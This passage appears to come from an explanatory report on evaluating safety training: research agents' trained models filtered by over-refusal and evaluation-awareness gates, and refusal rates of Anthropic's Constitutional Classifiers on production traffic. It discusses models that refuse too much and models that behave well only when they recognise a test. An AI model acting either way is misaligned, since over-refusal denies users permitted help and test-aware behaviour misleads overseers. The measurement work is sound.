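where $k$ is the number of behaviours that improved and $c_i$ is the fraction of the gap closed on each. Closing 40% of the gap on five behaviours scores the same as closing 20% on all ten. A behaviour that gets worse counts the same as one that stays put, so a separate gate rejected methods that caused a significant decline in any of them.

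Two further gates checked whether training had worsened over-refusal or evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and a model that behaved well only when it recognized a test would score well without being safer in use. The Petri judge rated each behavior from 1 (best) to 10, and the gates rejected a model if either rating was clearly worse than before training.

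The over-refusal gate did most of the work:

| | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Rejected by any gate | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best score among accepted models | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best score among rejected models | 48.0 | 54.4 |

Every rejected model that outscored the winner had failed the over-refusal gate. Without that gate, the agents in both runs would have selected a model that refused too much. The evaluation-awareness gate mattered less in the smaller run, where over-refusal was the only reason for 63 of the 73 rejections.

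Both winners only just passed. The winner for the 72-billion-parameter model had an average rating of 1.015, above the limit of 1.005, but passed because the lower end of its confidence interval was 1.004. When agents submit hundreds of models, the best accepted one is likely to be near the limit and may have been accepted partly by luck. The judge also rated over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations that measured safety, so it may have missed refusals of everyday requests.

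Chen and colleagues also tracked the variety of the agents' ideas in a set of runs on jailbreaks. They sorted the proposed methods into eight families and calculated the entropy over eleven methods at a time. The entropy fell to about 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of the eleven methods belong to one family. In the ten main runs, scores kept improving even as variety declined slightly. Low diversity isn't necessarily a failure in research that needs only one good method, but it would be for a red-teamer that has to find many different attacks.

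### Refusal rates on real traffic

Test prompts can't show how often ordinary users will meet a refusal. For that, developers need real traffic, which is why this check usually comes last. Anthropic has published refusal rates for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations with Claude and block content related to weapons of mass destruction. Each version's rate measures something slightly different:

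| Version | What the rate measures | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% | – |
| 2025 version | Increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers, in 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points | 3,800 extra refusals |
| 2026 version | Share of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the system flagged for refusal over a month | 0.05% | 500 refusals |

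Sharma and colleagues designed the prototype to be as robust as possible and acknowledged that its refusal rate was impractical. They reduced the rate by describing many more kinds of permitted content in the rules used to generate training data, and by adjusting the thresholds. But the 2025 version's rules were also narrower, covering only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38-point figure is also imprecise, because it amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Treated as a simple proportion, it has a margin of error of about 0.17 points in either direction.

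The 2026 figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They ran the new system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a "shadow deployment", in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting what users see. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. However, when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The new system's rate is about 32% lower than that. Much of the rest of the 87% drop probably comes from differences in thresholds, training and traffic.

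The 0.05% also counts every flagged query, some of which may have been harmful. It excludes refusals by Claude itself, so it is not the total refusal rate that users experience.

An average over all traffic can hide a complete failure on one subject. A classifier that refuses 500 requests per million could be blocking every request on a subject that accounts for one request in 2,000. Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) guards against this by measuring false alarms separately on different kinds of data, including prompts likely to set off a false alarm, harmless conversations that are hard to classify, and a random sample of long-context traffic used only for the final test.
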